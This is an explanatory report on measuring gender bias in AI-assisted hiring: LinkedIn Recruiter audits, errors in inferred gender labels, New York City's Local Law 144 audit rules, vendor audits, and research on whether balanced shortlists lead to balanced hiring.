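LinkedIn does not show outsiders a member's gender, so the researchers inferred it from first names. They looked up each name in US government records of baby names and chose the gender more often given that name. For names not in the records, they used two commercial services. About 600 people, or 2.3%, remained unlabelled. Two of the researchers then labelled 5,700 profiles by hand from full names and photographs, and their labels agreed with the automatic ones for 95% of people. The hand labels are also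 guesses, so this figure does not show how often the automatic labels were correct.

The effect of wrong labels on a measured share depends on how often each gender is mislabelled:

measured share of women = true share × (1 − error rate for women) + (1 − true share) × error rate for men

Gender-labeling errors that are equally common for men and women, in both the pool and the shortlist, make an imbalance look smaller, so they cannot explain why women appeared to be underrepresented. For example, if women are 30% of the pool and 20% of the shortlist, and 5% of each gender is mislabeled, the measured shares are 32% and 23%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 9.

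Labelling errors that are more common near the top of the ranking can make a gap appear where none exists. Suppose women are 30% of both the pool and the shortlist, and the software mislabels 5% of people in every group except women on the shortlist, of whom it mislabels 15%. Women's measured share is then 29% of the shortlist and 32% of the pool. Error rates could differ like this if many of the top candidates have names that are rare in US records. An auditor can check by labelling everyone in the top 25 by hand.

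Wrong gender labels do more damage when a system uses them to re-rank people. Suppose 300 women and 700 men match a search, and LinkedIn mislabels 5% of each. It would count 320 women, including 35 men, and reserve about 32 of the top 100 places for this group. If men tend to have higher scores, the mislabelled men will take more than their share of those places. If eight of them made the top 100, along with one woman mislabelled as a man, the list would have 25 women instead of 30, although by LinkedIn's labels the share of women would still match the share in the search results.

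Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson studied this problem in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (2021), using another of LinkedIn's published re-ranking methods. They applied it to rankings of chess players, company founders and equestrian athletes whose gender they knew. For the founders and athletes, this information came from their own descriptions of themselves. They compared re-ranking by the known genders with re-ranking by genders that software had inferred from names or faces.

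With one set of inferred labels, the re-ranked list of chess players was less fair than the original. The software had mistaken some highly ranked Asian men for women, so the method boosted women too little, and they received less attention than before re-ranking. The researchers advise against using inferred labels to re-rank unless the labels are extremely accurate. But their method balanced gender and ethnicity together, and ethnicity is much harder to infer from a name, so such errors should have less effect when balancing by gender alone.

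### Turnover from day to day

Recruiters may return to the same search over several days, so Behzad and colleagues also measured churn, the proportion of a group's members in the top k on one day who are no longer there on a later day.

In the detailed searches, 44.6% of the women in the top 25 had left it by the next day, compared with 37.6% of the men. Across 48 searches of both kinds, after adjusting for the number of days between rankings, women's turnover was 7.1 percentage points higher than men's in the top 25 and 3.7 points higher in the top 50. Both differences were statistically significant. The paper's summary gives a difference of about 7 points for both the top 25 and the top 50, but its detailed results support that figure only for the top 25. In the top 75 and top 100, turnover was almost the same for women and men.

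Women might drop out more often because they tend to rank closer to the cutoff, where a small change in order can remove them. The researchers could not tell whether people left because the system reshuffled the list or because they had found a job.

Higher turnover disadvantages a woman the recruiter has not yet noticed, because she has less time to be seen. The effect on women as a group depends on who replaces her. If another woman does, women's share of the list stays the same and recruiters see more women over the week. An audit of turnover should therefore report how many different women and men appeared on the list over the period, as well as how many left it.

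### Why the two accounts differ

The audit does not prove that LinkedIn's earlier figures were wrong, because almost everything about the two measurements differs.

| | LinkedIn's test | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2018 | December 2024 to May 2025 |
| Product | Recruiter | Recruiter Lite |
| Searches | Real searches by hundreds of thousands of users | 72 searches by researchers in the main test |
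| Source of gender | LinkedIn's own inference | First names |
| Average MinSkew at 100 | −0.259 by score, −0.011 re-ranked | −0.213 |

The audit's figure is much closer to LinkedIn's result without re-ranking than to its result with re-ranking. One possible explanation is that LinkedIn no longer uses DetGreedy, or does not use it in Recruiter Lite. LinkedIn's later statements are consistent with this. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy of judging the models behind Recruiter's search by predictive parity, which means that women and men with the same score should be equally likely to be suitable.

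A model can meet that standard and still put few women in the top 25, if fewer women have high scores. The policy mentions re-ranking to match the qualified pool only as an example of a further step, separate from the model. Another example is a notice shown to recruiters when their results include few women, which Behzad and colleagues never saw in their searches.

LinkedIn may also still re-rank the results, but the researchers measured them differently. Hidden profiles and disagreements over gender labels would make a balanced list look less balanced. They are unlikely to explain the whole difference in searches with almost complete data, where women still had sharply negative skew near the top.

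LinkedIn does not appear to have replied publicly to the audit. In late 2025 it did respond to a separate complaint that its feed showed women's posts to fewer people. Sakshi Jain, its head of responsible AI, wrote that LinkedIn's systems do not use demographic information to decide what is visible in the feed (Fortune, 2025). A spokesperson told AFP that the company's algorithms "do not use gender as a ranking signal" (via SpaceDaily).

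The complaint was about posts, so LinkedIn's statement can't be taken as an answer about Recruiter. If it did cover candidate search, DetGreedy would no longer be in use, since the method cannot work without gender. LinkedIn could settle the question by saying whether re-ranking is still active in each product and by publishing the numbers of women and men in the top 25 and in the full results for the same searches.

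## Would the audits that laws require catch a skewed shortlist?

LinkedIn does not publish its gender counts, so outsiders had to reconstruct them. New York City, by contrast, requires employers that use certain kinds of hiring software to publish figures on how it treats women and men. For software that scores applicants, however, those figures describe the upper half of the pool, while a recruiter who reads the top 100 of 4,800 résumés sees only about the top 2%.

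### What New York City requires

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's consumer and worker protection agency set out the calculations for these audits in *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which took effect in July 2023.

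If the software selects candidates or sorts them into groups, the auditor calculates the selection-rate ratio, which the rule calls the impact ratio. In one of the agency's examples, a résumé-screening tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, which gives a ratio of 0.98.

If the software gives scores, the auditor uses the median, the score in the middle of the whole sample:

scoring rate = members of a group who score above the median / all members of the group

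impact ratio = scoring rate of a group / scoring rate of the highest-scoring group

In the agency's example of a tool that scores "culture fit", 54.3% of 92 men and 44.7% of 76 women scored above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.82.

Auditors must repeat the calculations for ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and ethnicity. The published summary must include each group's size, rate and ratio, and the number of people whose sex or ethnicity is unknown. The rule sets no pass mark, so an employer whose software has a ratio of 0.3 can meet the audit requirement by publishing that figure, although it may still face a discrimination claim under other laws.

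A résumé-scoring model with a top-100 shortlist fits both sets of instructions, because the model scores every applicant and the cutoff then selects 100 of them. The rule mentions rankings as a type of output but gives no separate calculation for them. An auditor who treats the shortlist as a selection will measure how many people of each gender recruiters see, while one who treats the software as a scoring tool will measure how many of each gender score in the top half.

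### Why the median can miss the top

The choice makes a large difference even when the bias is simple. The table shows three invented models that each score 2,400 women and 2,400 men, with normally distributed scores. Two of the models appeared in the earlier discussion of average error.

| Difference in scores | Women above the median | Men above the median | Ratio at the median | Women and men in the top 100 | Ratio in the top 100 |
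|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower | 46% | 54% | 0.85 | 38 and 62 | 0.62 |
| Women's average is 0.28 standard deviations lower | 44% | 56% | 0.80 | 34 and 66 | 0.51 |
| Same average, but men's scores are 10% more spread out | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 38 and 62 | 0.62 |

If the four-fifths rule is applied to the median figures, the first model passes comfortably and the second is at the limit. A model of this kind can therefore give women barely half of men's chance of being shortlisted without its ratio at the median falling below 0.8.

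In the first two cases, a reader who tested the median figures for chance would notice that the scores were related to gender, because chance alone would almost never produce a split of 46% to 54% among 4,800 applicants. It would be a mistake to treat the ratio of 0.85 as reassuring just because it is above 0.8. In the third case, the median figures give no warning.

Before the city adopted the rule, the audit firm Holistic AI warned of a related problem in its comment on *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the agency's consultation page. It said that bimodal distributions, which have two separate peaks, can make the scoring measure misleading. As an extreme example, suppose half of the women score 0.51 and half score 0.10, while half of the men score 0.90 and half score 0.20. The median is between 0.20 and 0.51, so exactly half of each gender is above it and the ratio is a perfect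 1, even though the top 100 are all men.

An auditor can avoid these errors by calculating the ratio at the point where recruiters stop reading. The only data this requires about applicants are their scores, their gender and the vacancy they applied for.

### What Eightfold's audit shows

Eightfold AI, which sells software that matches candidates to jobs, published an unusually detailed summary of its bias audit in *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026). Its model rates each candidate's fit with a role from zero to five stars, in half-star steps. Eightfold ran the tests itself, and the audit firm BABL AI gave the model a passing result in March 2026.

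| | Candidate assessments | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10,435,471 | 62.8% | 1.000 |
| Men | 13,381,312 | 60.5% | 0.962 |

These figures are good evidence against a large penalty that affects women in every job. They come from two years of assessments, in which women did slightly better than men. However, they exclude another 75 million records because the candidate's gender was unknown. Gender was available for only 24% of the total, and the people who reported it may differ from those who did not.

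The figures are also compatible with very different shortlists. Suppose the model's scores were normally distributed before it rounded them to half-stars, and the pool contained 2,400 women and 2,400 men. The published rates would then imply about 54 women in the top 100 if both genders' scores were equally spread out, but about 40 if men's scores were 10% more spread out.

Rounding leaves only 11 possible ratings, so hundreds of applicants for a popular vacancy could tie for the highest one. The published scoring rates do not measure the effect of whatever rule breaks the tie.

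Ties also affect the scoring rates. The city's rule counts only candidates who score above the median, but Eightfold says it counts those "at or above" it. About 61.5% of the candidates of known gender met Eightfold's definition. If the median was calculated from these candidates, at most half of them scored above it, so at least 11% scored exactly at it.

Leaving out the people exactly at the median could change the result. For example, if 20% of women and 8% of men were exactly at the median, 42.8% of women and 52.5% of men would be above it. Women's rate would then be 0.82 times men's, instead of slightly higher. The summary does not give the numbers needed to check this.

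Eightfold writes that women scored at higher rates than men in every ethnic group, but its own table shows a rate of 62.1% for Asian women and 64.1% for Asian men. This reversal does not appear in the overall comparison of women and men.

A summary would answer most of these questions if it gave the number of women and men in each vacancy's pool and in its top 25 or top 100. Eightfold's summary combines all vacancies, which can hide a problem even when the auditor measures the right part of the ranking.

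### How combining jobs hides opposite gaps

Suppose an employer uses the same software to fill two jobs, each with 500 women and 500 men in the pool and 50 places on the shortlist.

| Job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 15 of 500 | 35 of 500 | 0.43 |
| Nurse | 35 of 500 | 15 of 500 | 0.43 |
| Both jobs together | 50 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 | 1.00 |

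The combined ratio is perfect even though women are less than half as likely as men to be shortlisted for engineering jobs, and men are less than half as likely as women to be shortlisted for nursing jobs. The two gaps cancel out in the ratio, but women's advantage in nursing doesn't help a woman who wants to be an engineer.

Combining jobs can also create a gap that neither job has. Suppose a model shortlists 10% of applicants for one job (20 of 200 women and 80 of 800 men) and 5% for another (40 of 800 women and 10 of 200 men). The rates for women and men are equal within each job, but the combined rates are 6% for women and 9% for men, a ratio of 0.67, because most of the women applied for the job with the lower rate.

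Combining vacancies can still help distinguish bias from chance, provided the auditor first compares each shortlist with its own pool. For the engineers and nurses, each list should have about 25 women, with a standard deviation of 3.4. One list has 10 fewer and the other 10 more, so the differences cancel out when added. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation and squaring the result removes the signs. The squares add up to 16.8, and chance would produce a total at least that large only about 0.02% of the time. An auditor who reports both the sum of the differences and the sum of the squares can detect a bias that always favours one gender as well as biases that vary by job.

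New York's rule does not require this. It allows an audit to use data from several employers, and employers can rely on the result if they contributed their own data or have never used the software. In the agency's résumé-screening example, a vendor supplies data from multiple employers, and the auditor calculates one ratio for women and men.

### Millions of applications, job by job

Pooling has hidden disparities in a deployed hiring system, although mainly by race. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the applicants took online tests from pymetrics, which assesses people by how they play games rather than by their résumés. For each client, pymetrics trained a model on at least 50 current employees in the role, then recommended applicants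 who scored above 0.5.

The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate was below 80% of the highest group's rate and the difference was statistically significant. When they combined all the positions, they found no adverse impact on any racial group. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers had found the same.

When the researchers examined positions separately and corrected for the number of tests, 10.6% showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people and 14.7% of those from Asian people. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the research team, reports 25.9% and 14.7% as shares of applicants rather than applications. According to the paper, the shares of applicants who applied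 to at least one such position are higher, at 30.7% and 18.5%.

The results for gender were much less striking. Overall, pymetrics recommended 55.1% of women and 55.7% of men. At the level of individual positions, 17 showed adverse impact against women (1.75% of those with enough data), and one showed it against men. Only 0.56% of women's applications went to those 17 positions. Disparities for Black and Asian women were much more common, but Bommasani and colleagues found similar patterns for Black and Asian men.

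Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it, which may be one reason the gender differences were small. Missing data may also have hidden some differences, since 52% of applicants had no recorded gender.

The findings on gender can't be applied directly to shortlists, because pymetrics recommended an average of 58% of applicants for each position. If women scored an average of 0.2 standard deviations lower than men in an evenly split pool of 4,800, the selection-rate ratio would be 0.87 for a model that recommended 58% of applicants and 0.62 for one that recommended only the top 100. A position could therefore pass the researchers' test even if the highest scorers were mostly men.

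Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact separately for each position. They criticise New York's guidance for not distinguishing between ratios for a single position and ratios combined across positions. They give the example of software that recommends only men to be doctors and only women to be nurses, which could still select men and women at equal rates overall.

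### Gender gaps that cancel out across occupations

*Automating inequality?*, published in PNAS in November 2026, found a milder version of that pattern when language models both wrote and evaluated résumés. The project began as *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (2024), a plan that researchers at Bocconi University in Italy registered publicly in advance.

Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports that researchers used six models to generate 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, randomly assigning each candidate's gender. After they removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify a candidate's gender 81% of the time. The average gap in screening scores between women and men was close to zero, but women were at a disadvantage in some male-dominated occupations and had an advantage in some female-dominated ones.

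SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of expert reactions, reports a score gap of about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations. Where women held fewer than 10% of jobs, a woman's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 percentage points lower than a man's. Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor at Toulouse Business School, argued in the collection that audits should examine each occupation separately, because an audit based on averages would approve an unfair system.

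A 4.8-point gap matters more when fewer people pass. If 50% of men passed, the selection-rate ratio would be 0.90, but if only 20% did, it would be 0.76. The figure can't be applied directly to a shortlist that takes 2% of applicants, because men's chance of selection would be smaller than 4.8%.

Instructing the models did not reliably correct the bias. Asking them to be neutral left much of it in place, and asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, far more than was needed to close the original gap. Giving more specific details about education and experience reduced some differences in how the models wrote the résumés, but did not remove all the differences in how they assessed them.

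The experiment used English résumés and the US labour market, and it did not follow real applicants. The results also varied by model and by whether the researchers signalled gender with a name or an explicit statement. They cannot be used to predict the gap at any one employer, but they help explain why earlier tests of language models disagreed. The same model could appear to prefer men in a test with more engineering jobs and women in a test with more nursing jobs.

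### Whether employers comply

Even a well-designed calculation can't reveal a skewed shortlist if the employer never commissions an audit. New York's rule covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer may decide that the rule doesn't apply because its recruiters give more weight to their own reading of the résumés. An outsider would find this hard to dispute, even if the recruiters read only the résumés that the software ranked highest.

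Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research on "null compliance". When employers can decide for themselves whether the law covers them, the absence of a published audit does not show whether they are breaking it. Published audits may also not be typical, because an employer with poor results has more reason to conclude that it is exempt.

The New York State Comptroller audited how New York City enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

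RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city had found one. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), the city had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit. Applicants most need outside help in those cases, since they may not know that software scored them. The 17 instances concern compliance with the law, not whether the software favoured either gender.

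### The four-fifths rule in US law

Federal employment law is better suited to detecting a skewed shortlist in one respect, because its guidance applies to selection rates for each job. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination, and the 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection contain the four-fifths rule. As Bommasani and colleagues apply the rule, a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 warrants scrutiny if the difference is also statistically significant.

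A shortlist of 38 women and 62 men from an evenly split pool of 4,800 meets both conditions. Its ratio, calculated from these counts, is 0.61, and the difference is 2.4 standard errors, above the usual threshold of 1.96. An employer that published only the median figures for the same software could satisfy New York's audit requirement even if its shortlist gave grounds for an investigation under the federal standard.

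The requirement for statistical significance makes smaller vacancies harder to judge. If a shortlist has three women and seven men from a pool of 50 women and 50 men, the women's selection rate is 0.43 times the men's, but the difference is 1.3 standard errors, which is too small to be statistically significant.

A low ratio can be enough to start an investigation and can serve as evidence in court, but it does not by itself make an employer's conduct illegal. The outcome may depend on whether another procedure would meet the same business need with less effect on the disadvantaged group. A ratio above 0.8 does not guarantee legality either, because the rule is guidance for deciding what to investigate.

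Enforcement of this part of the law has become less certain. In 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which targets disparate-impact liability, the principle that a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. The order can change what federal agencies pursue, though it can't repeal Title VII. Bommasani and colleagues considered the order's eventual effect on employment discrimination policy unclear.

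### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act instead classifies software as high-risk if it filters job applications or evaluates candidates. This classification brings duties to manage risks, check data for possible bias, keep records and provide human oversight. The duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

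The Act sets no minimum selection-rate ratio and does not require a test at the median or in the top 100. Providers and employers can therefore measure the shortlist that recruiters read, job by job, but they could also choose an average that conceals the imbalance. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that their position-by-position method could inform risk management under the Act, although the ratio they used comes from US law.

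## Does a balanced shortlist mean fair selection and balanced hiring?

Under the four-fifths rule, a lopsided shortlist is a reason to investigate. The investigation has to find the cause, because very different causes can produce the same numbers. A balanced shortlist can also be misleading, because it may leave out many of the best women, and even an unbiased manager may hire mostly men from it.

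### What can make a shortlist lopsided

A shortlist may have few women because few applied, because those who applied had weaker qualifications, because the employer's measures of qualification understate women's abilities, or because the model marks women down. Several of these causes can operate at once, but each leaves different evidence.

| Possible cause | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|
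| Few women applied | Women's share of the pool is below their share of the occupation, and women and men in the pool have similar selection rates |
| Women in the pool are less qualified | Trustworthy measures show a gap, and qualified women and men reach the shortlist at the same rate |
| The measures understate women's abilities | A second, independent measure shows a smaller gap, or women do better in the job than men with the same rating |
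| The model marks women down | In mixed pools of matched résumés, the women's versions reach the shortlist less often |

If one gender in the applicant pool is more often qualified, a shortlist can meet one standard of fairness and fail another. Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply for a job, and 100 of the women and 150 of the men are qualified. A shortlist of 40 qualified women and 60 qualified men includes 40% of each qualified group, so it meets equality of opportunity. But it includes 8% of all the women and 12% of all the men. The ratio of these selection rates is 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule.

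Whether women are less qualified than men can depend on the measure. In *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) studied records of 799,000 applicants at eight US technology companies. Women had about half a year less experience than men who applied for the same job and were 7% less likely to hold a doctorate. However, they were 7% more likely to have a master's degree and 5% more likely to have attended a highly ranked university. Their skills matched the job description about as well as the men's did. An employer who valued experience most would rate the women slightly lower, while one who valued education most would probably rate them slightly higher.

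The same records show how applicants' choice of jobs can look like bias. In the researchers' test data, 14.9% of women and 15.8% of men passed the initial screening. But in a larger part of the data, among applicants for the same job with similar experience, education and skills, men were 1.3 percentage points less likely to pass. (A note under the paper's results has this reversed, but the figures and the main text agree that women had the advantage.) The differences in experience and skills are too small to explain the reversal. A more likely reason is that women more often applied for jobs with lower pass rates.

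The applicant pool can also hide a problem that began before anyone applied. Many employers use sourcing algorithms to find potential candidates or decide who sees a vacancy. Simulations in *Sourcing algorithms* (2024) suggest that these algorithms can reduce the diversity of new hires while making the selection figures look good.

For example, suppose women are 40% of the qualified people in an occupation, but an advert reaches only the strongest of these women. The applicant pool has 60 women and 340 men, and the shortlist has 20 women and 80 men. A third of the women make the shortlist, compared with 24% of the men, so an auditor who looked only at selection rates would conclude that men were at a disadvantage. But women make up 20% of the shortlist, which is half their share of the qualified workforce.

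### How a balanced list can be unfair

Suppose the 100 best candidates in an evenly split pool are 50 women and 50 men. A model's shortlist also has 50 women and 50 men, so the selection-rate ratio is 1, and women's share of the list matches their share of both the pool and the best candidates. But the list includes only 30 of the 50 best women (60%), compared with 45 of the 50 best men (90%).

Twenty of the best women have lost their places to weaker women. This could happen if a model scores women less accurately, perhaps because its training data included few of them, and the employer then reserves half of the places for women. A model that penalises career breaks could have the same effect, because women without breaks would replace stronger women who had taken them.

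The harm can continue after the shortlist. The women on this list are weaker on average than the men, even though the best women and men in the pool are equally good. A manager who hires from it may conclude that women perform worse, and the manager's ratings may later become training data for another model.

Counting the women and men on a shortlist cannot detect any of this. In FairCVtest, the remedy that produced the more even shortlist included fewer of the best women. An employer without true scores could ask assessors to review a random sample of candidates from both sides of the cutoff, with names and scores hidden, and compare how many strong women and strong men the model had left out.

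### Parity when the measures of merit are biased

Biased labels of who is qualified can make a shortlist appear to meet equality of opportunity when it does not, which is one reason to consider parity instead. In the earlier pool of 500 women and 500 men, assessors labelled 100 women and 150 men as qualified. Suppose they overlooked another 50 qualified women, so that 150 women and 150 men were actually qualified.

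The table compares two possible shortlists, both containing only people the assessors recognised as qualified. Each cell gives a qualified woman's chance and a qualified man's chance of being on the list.

| Shortlist | If the labels are right | If the labels missed 50 women |
|---|---|---|
| 40 women and 60 men | 40% and 40% | 27% and 40% |
| 50 women and 50 men | 50% and 33% | 33% and 33% |

If the labels are right, the even list gives qualified men two-thirds of qualified women's chance of being shortlisted. If 50 qualified women were wrongly labeled unqualified, the 40–60 list gives qualified women two-thirds of qualified men's chance. The two gaps are equally large, so the choice between the lists depends on how good the evidence for the labels is.

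One argument for parity is that an employer can adopt it without waiting for unbiased labels. Parity may also partly offset unfairness that began earlier. Parasurama and Ipeirotis cite studies in which women avoided applying for male-dominated jobs because they expected discrimination. The policy they focus on therefore goes further than statistical parity and shortlists equal numbers of women and men, whatever the gender mix of the applicant pool.

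The main argument against parity is that if the labels are accurate, some qualified men lose places because of their gender, and the employer may have to choose weaker candidates. Even if the labels are biased, parity changes how many women are on the list but does not improve how those women are chosen. In the example, the 50 women whom the assessors overlooked cannot appear on either list. Parasurama and Ipeirotis also cite research in which affirmative action led people to doubt the competence of women and minorities, including those who had not benefited from it.

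Theoretical models support both answers to this question. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2023) review several in *Hiring with Algorithmic Fairness Constraints*, an earlier version of their study. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) examined the Rooney Rule, which requires American football teams to interview at least one minority candidate for head coach. They showed that when decision-makers are biased, such a rule can increase both minority hiring and the benefit to the employer. Fershtman and Pavan (2021) showed that adding minority candidates to a pool can backfire if evaluations of them are less precise, even without bias.

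The case for parity is therefore strongest when there is independent evidence that the labels understate women's abilities. A gap in the labels is not enough, since it could reflect a real difference in ability. Where the labels are doubtful, improving them would help the overlooked women more than a quota would.

One way to improve shortlists is to give some places to candidates whose prospects are uncertain and see how they do. MIT Sloan's *MIT Study finds design of hiring algorithm impacts quality and diversity* (2020) reports that screening algorithms designed to explore in this way selected candidates who were both better and more diverse. Merit and diversity therefore need not conflict, especially when an employer's past choices provide little information about some groups.

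### Why balanced shortlists may not lead to balanced hiring

In 2016, Facebook introduced a scheme that gave recruiters one point for each hire and a bonus point if the hire increased diversity. According to press reports that Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2023) cite, many of the candidates recruiters found under the scheme didn't receive offers, and recruiters soon went back to their usual methods. Some former recruiters partly blamed the way the engineering department reviewed candidates.

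People usually attribute such failures to biased managers, sometimes with good reason. The same paper describes a study by Peng and colleagues (2019) in which a more balanced list of candidates corrected people's bias for some jobs but made no difference for heavily gendered ones, such as nanny. Parasurama and Ipeirotis show that a balanced shortlist can also fail to produce balanced hiring when the manager has no bias.

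In their 2025 model, an algorithm scores all the applicants, and the employer shortlists equal numbers of women and men by using a lower cutoff for whichever gender has fewer applicants. A manager then scores everyone on the shortlist and hires those above a cutoff that is the same for both genders. In the model, women and men in the pool are equally good, and neither the algorithm nor the manager favours either gender.

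In a small example of the model, eight men and four women apply for a job with three openings. The algorithm ranks the women 2nd, 5th, 8th and 11th, so they are evenly spread. The shortlist consists of the top three women and the top three men.

| Candidate on the shortlist | Algorithm's rank | Outcome if the manager ranks people the same way | Chance of a job if the manager's ranking is unrelated |
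|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 1st | Hired | 50% |
| Woman | 2nd | Hired | 50% |
| Man | 3rd | Hired | 50% |
| Man | 4th | Not hired | 50% |
| Woman | 5th | Not hired | 50% |
| Woman | 8th | Not hired | 50% |

If the manager agrees completely with the algorithm, one of the three people hired is a woman. In that case, adding a lower-ranked woman to balance the shortlist does not change who is hired. If the manager's ranking is unrelated to the algorithm's, everyone on the shortlist has the same chance of being hired, and women get half of the jobs on average.

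Real managers are usually somewhere in between. Parasurama and Ipeirotis measure the agreement with a correlation, θ, which is 0 if the two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. Scores in the model follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A shortlisted candidate's chance of being hired is:

P(hired | screening score s) = Φ((θs − t) / √(1 − θ²))

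Here t is the manager's cutoff, and Φ is defined as before. Gender doesn't appear in the formula, so a woman and a man with the same screening score have the same chance. But the women on the shortlist have lower screening scores on average, because their cutoff was lower, and a higher θ makes those scores matter more to the manager.

For example, suppose 300 women and 700 men apply, and the shortlist has 50 of each. These are the top 17% of the women but the top 7% of the men, so the women's screening scores average 1.50 and the men's 1.91. If the correlation θ between screening scores and the manager's scores is 0.43, this gap of 0.41 shrinks to 0.18 in the manager's scores. If the manager then hires ten people, about 4.2 will be women on average. The number would be 5 if the two scores were uncorrelated and 3 if they were perfectly correlated.

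Women also lose places if the algorithm predicts the manager's opinion less accurately for them than for men. Luck then plays a larger part in which women reach the shortlist, and fewer of them impress the manager. The model also assumes that the women and men in the pool are equally good. If the women are weaker on average, a balanced shortlist does even less to balance hiring, and if they are stronger, it may be unnecessary.

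### Evidence from eight technology companies

Parasurama and Ipeirotis used the eight companies' records, which cover 3,608 vacancies, to estimate how closely screening and managers' decisions agree. For a typical vacancy, about 36 people passed the initial screening, seven got past the first interview and two received offers.

The records show who passed each stage but not how highly anyone scored. To estimate the scores, the researchers trained two language models on the résumés and job details, one to predict the screeners' decisions and the other to predict the managers'. Managers had assessed only people who passed the screening, so the researchers gave more weight to those who had been unlikely to pass, to make the group more like the full pool. Given one person who passed and one who didn't, the screening model ranked them correctly 83% of the time. The manager model did so only 68%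 of the time, partly because it had no information from the interview.

The average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.43. The researchers then simulated the effect of a balanced shortlist for vacancies where fewer than half of the applicants were women. The table gives the results for six of the job categories and overall.

| Job category | Correlation | Women among applicants | Women on the shortlist | Women after the first interview |
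|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and technical | 0.45 | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| Product and design | 0.44 | 33% | 50% | 43% |
| Finance and accounting | 0.49 | 35% | 50% | 45% |
| Legal and PR | 0.35 | 35% | 50% | 44% |
| Customer service | 0.44 | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| Human resources | 0.40 | 41% | 50% | 46% |
| Overall | 0.43 | 31% | 50% | 41% |

Without the balancing rule, women's overall share would have stayed at 31% throughout. The rule raised it by ten points, about half as much as it raised their share of the shortlist. The figures stop after the first interview, and women's share of hires would match their share at that point only if the later stages were neutral.

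Interview results can fail the four-fifths rule even when managers ignore gender completely. For example, if women make up half of the shortlist and 41% of those who pass the interview, their selection rate is 0.69 times men's, below the rule's threshold of 0.8. An auditor who looked only at the interview stage could easily blame the managers. A fairer test would compare women and men with the same screening score, who should have equal chances of passing if the managers are unbiased.

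Parasurama and Ipeirotis attribute much of the variation between jobs to the correlation, which they suggest is higher in technical work because résumés show technical skills more clearly. The table gives only limited support for this. Finance and legal jobs have the highest and lowest correlations of the six categories, but both start with 35% women and end with almost the same share. Engineering does worst mainly because it has the fewest women applicants, so its cutoff for women must fall furthest.

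A comparison of 254 individual vacancies supports the theory better. After adjustment for women's share of the applicants, women's share after the interview was about nine points lower at a correlation of 0.6 than at 0.2. But the correlations and outcomes came from the same simulated scores, so the results are consistent with the theory but don't show that real managers behave this way.

The correlation may also be too high, because both models read the same résumés, while a real manager learns new things about candidates in an interview. If that new information often changes the manager's mind, a balanced shortlist would lead to more balanced hiring than it does in the simulation.

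### Choosing an algorithm that complements the manager

The proposed remedy is to use a screening algorithm that predicts job performance well but does not simply reproduce the manager's opinion. Given two equally accurate products, an employer should choose the one whose scores correlate less with its managers' assessments. Parasurama and Ipeirotis prove that this also improves the average quality of the people hired when the correlation is low enough, because scores that repeat the manager's assessment add little information.

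This advice conflicts with the common practice of training an algorithm on managers' past decisions, which makes the correlation as high as possible. Training on job performance avoids that but does not directly control the correlation. A more elaborate method trains the algorithm to predict performance while discouraging it from reproducing the managers' judgements.

The researchers tested a simpler version, which shortlists equal numbers of women and men, chosen so that the two groups have high screening scores and similar predicted scores from the manager. In simulations of seven screening methods, it led to the largest share of women among those hired.

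Statistical parity slightly reduced women's share compared with no rule, because women had been passing the initial screening at a higher rate than men. Rules that equalised the algorithm's error rates made little difference, since those rates were already similar for women and men.

The new method appeared to reduce the quality of hires only slightly. However, the researchers had no data on job performance, so they generated artificial quality scores with assumed correlations to the screening and manager scores. The algorithm can also make the two groups' predicted scores similar by shortlisting women who are more likely to impress the manager or men who are less likely to. An employer that tried the method would need to check which was happening, and managers who expect software to copy their preferences might resist it.

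### Field experiments on AI in technology recruitment

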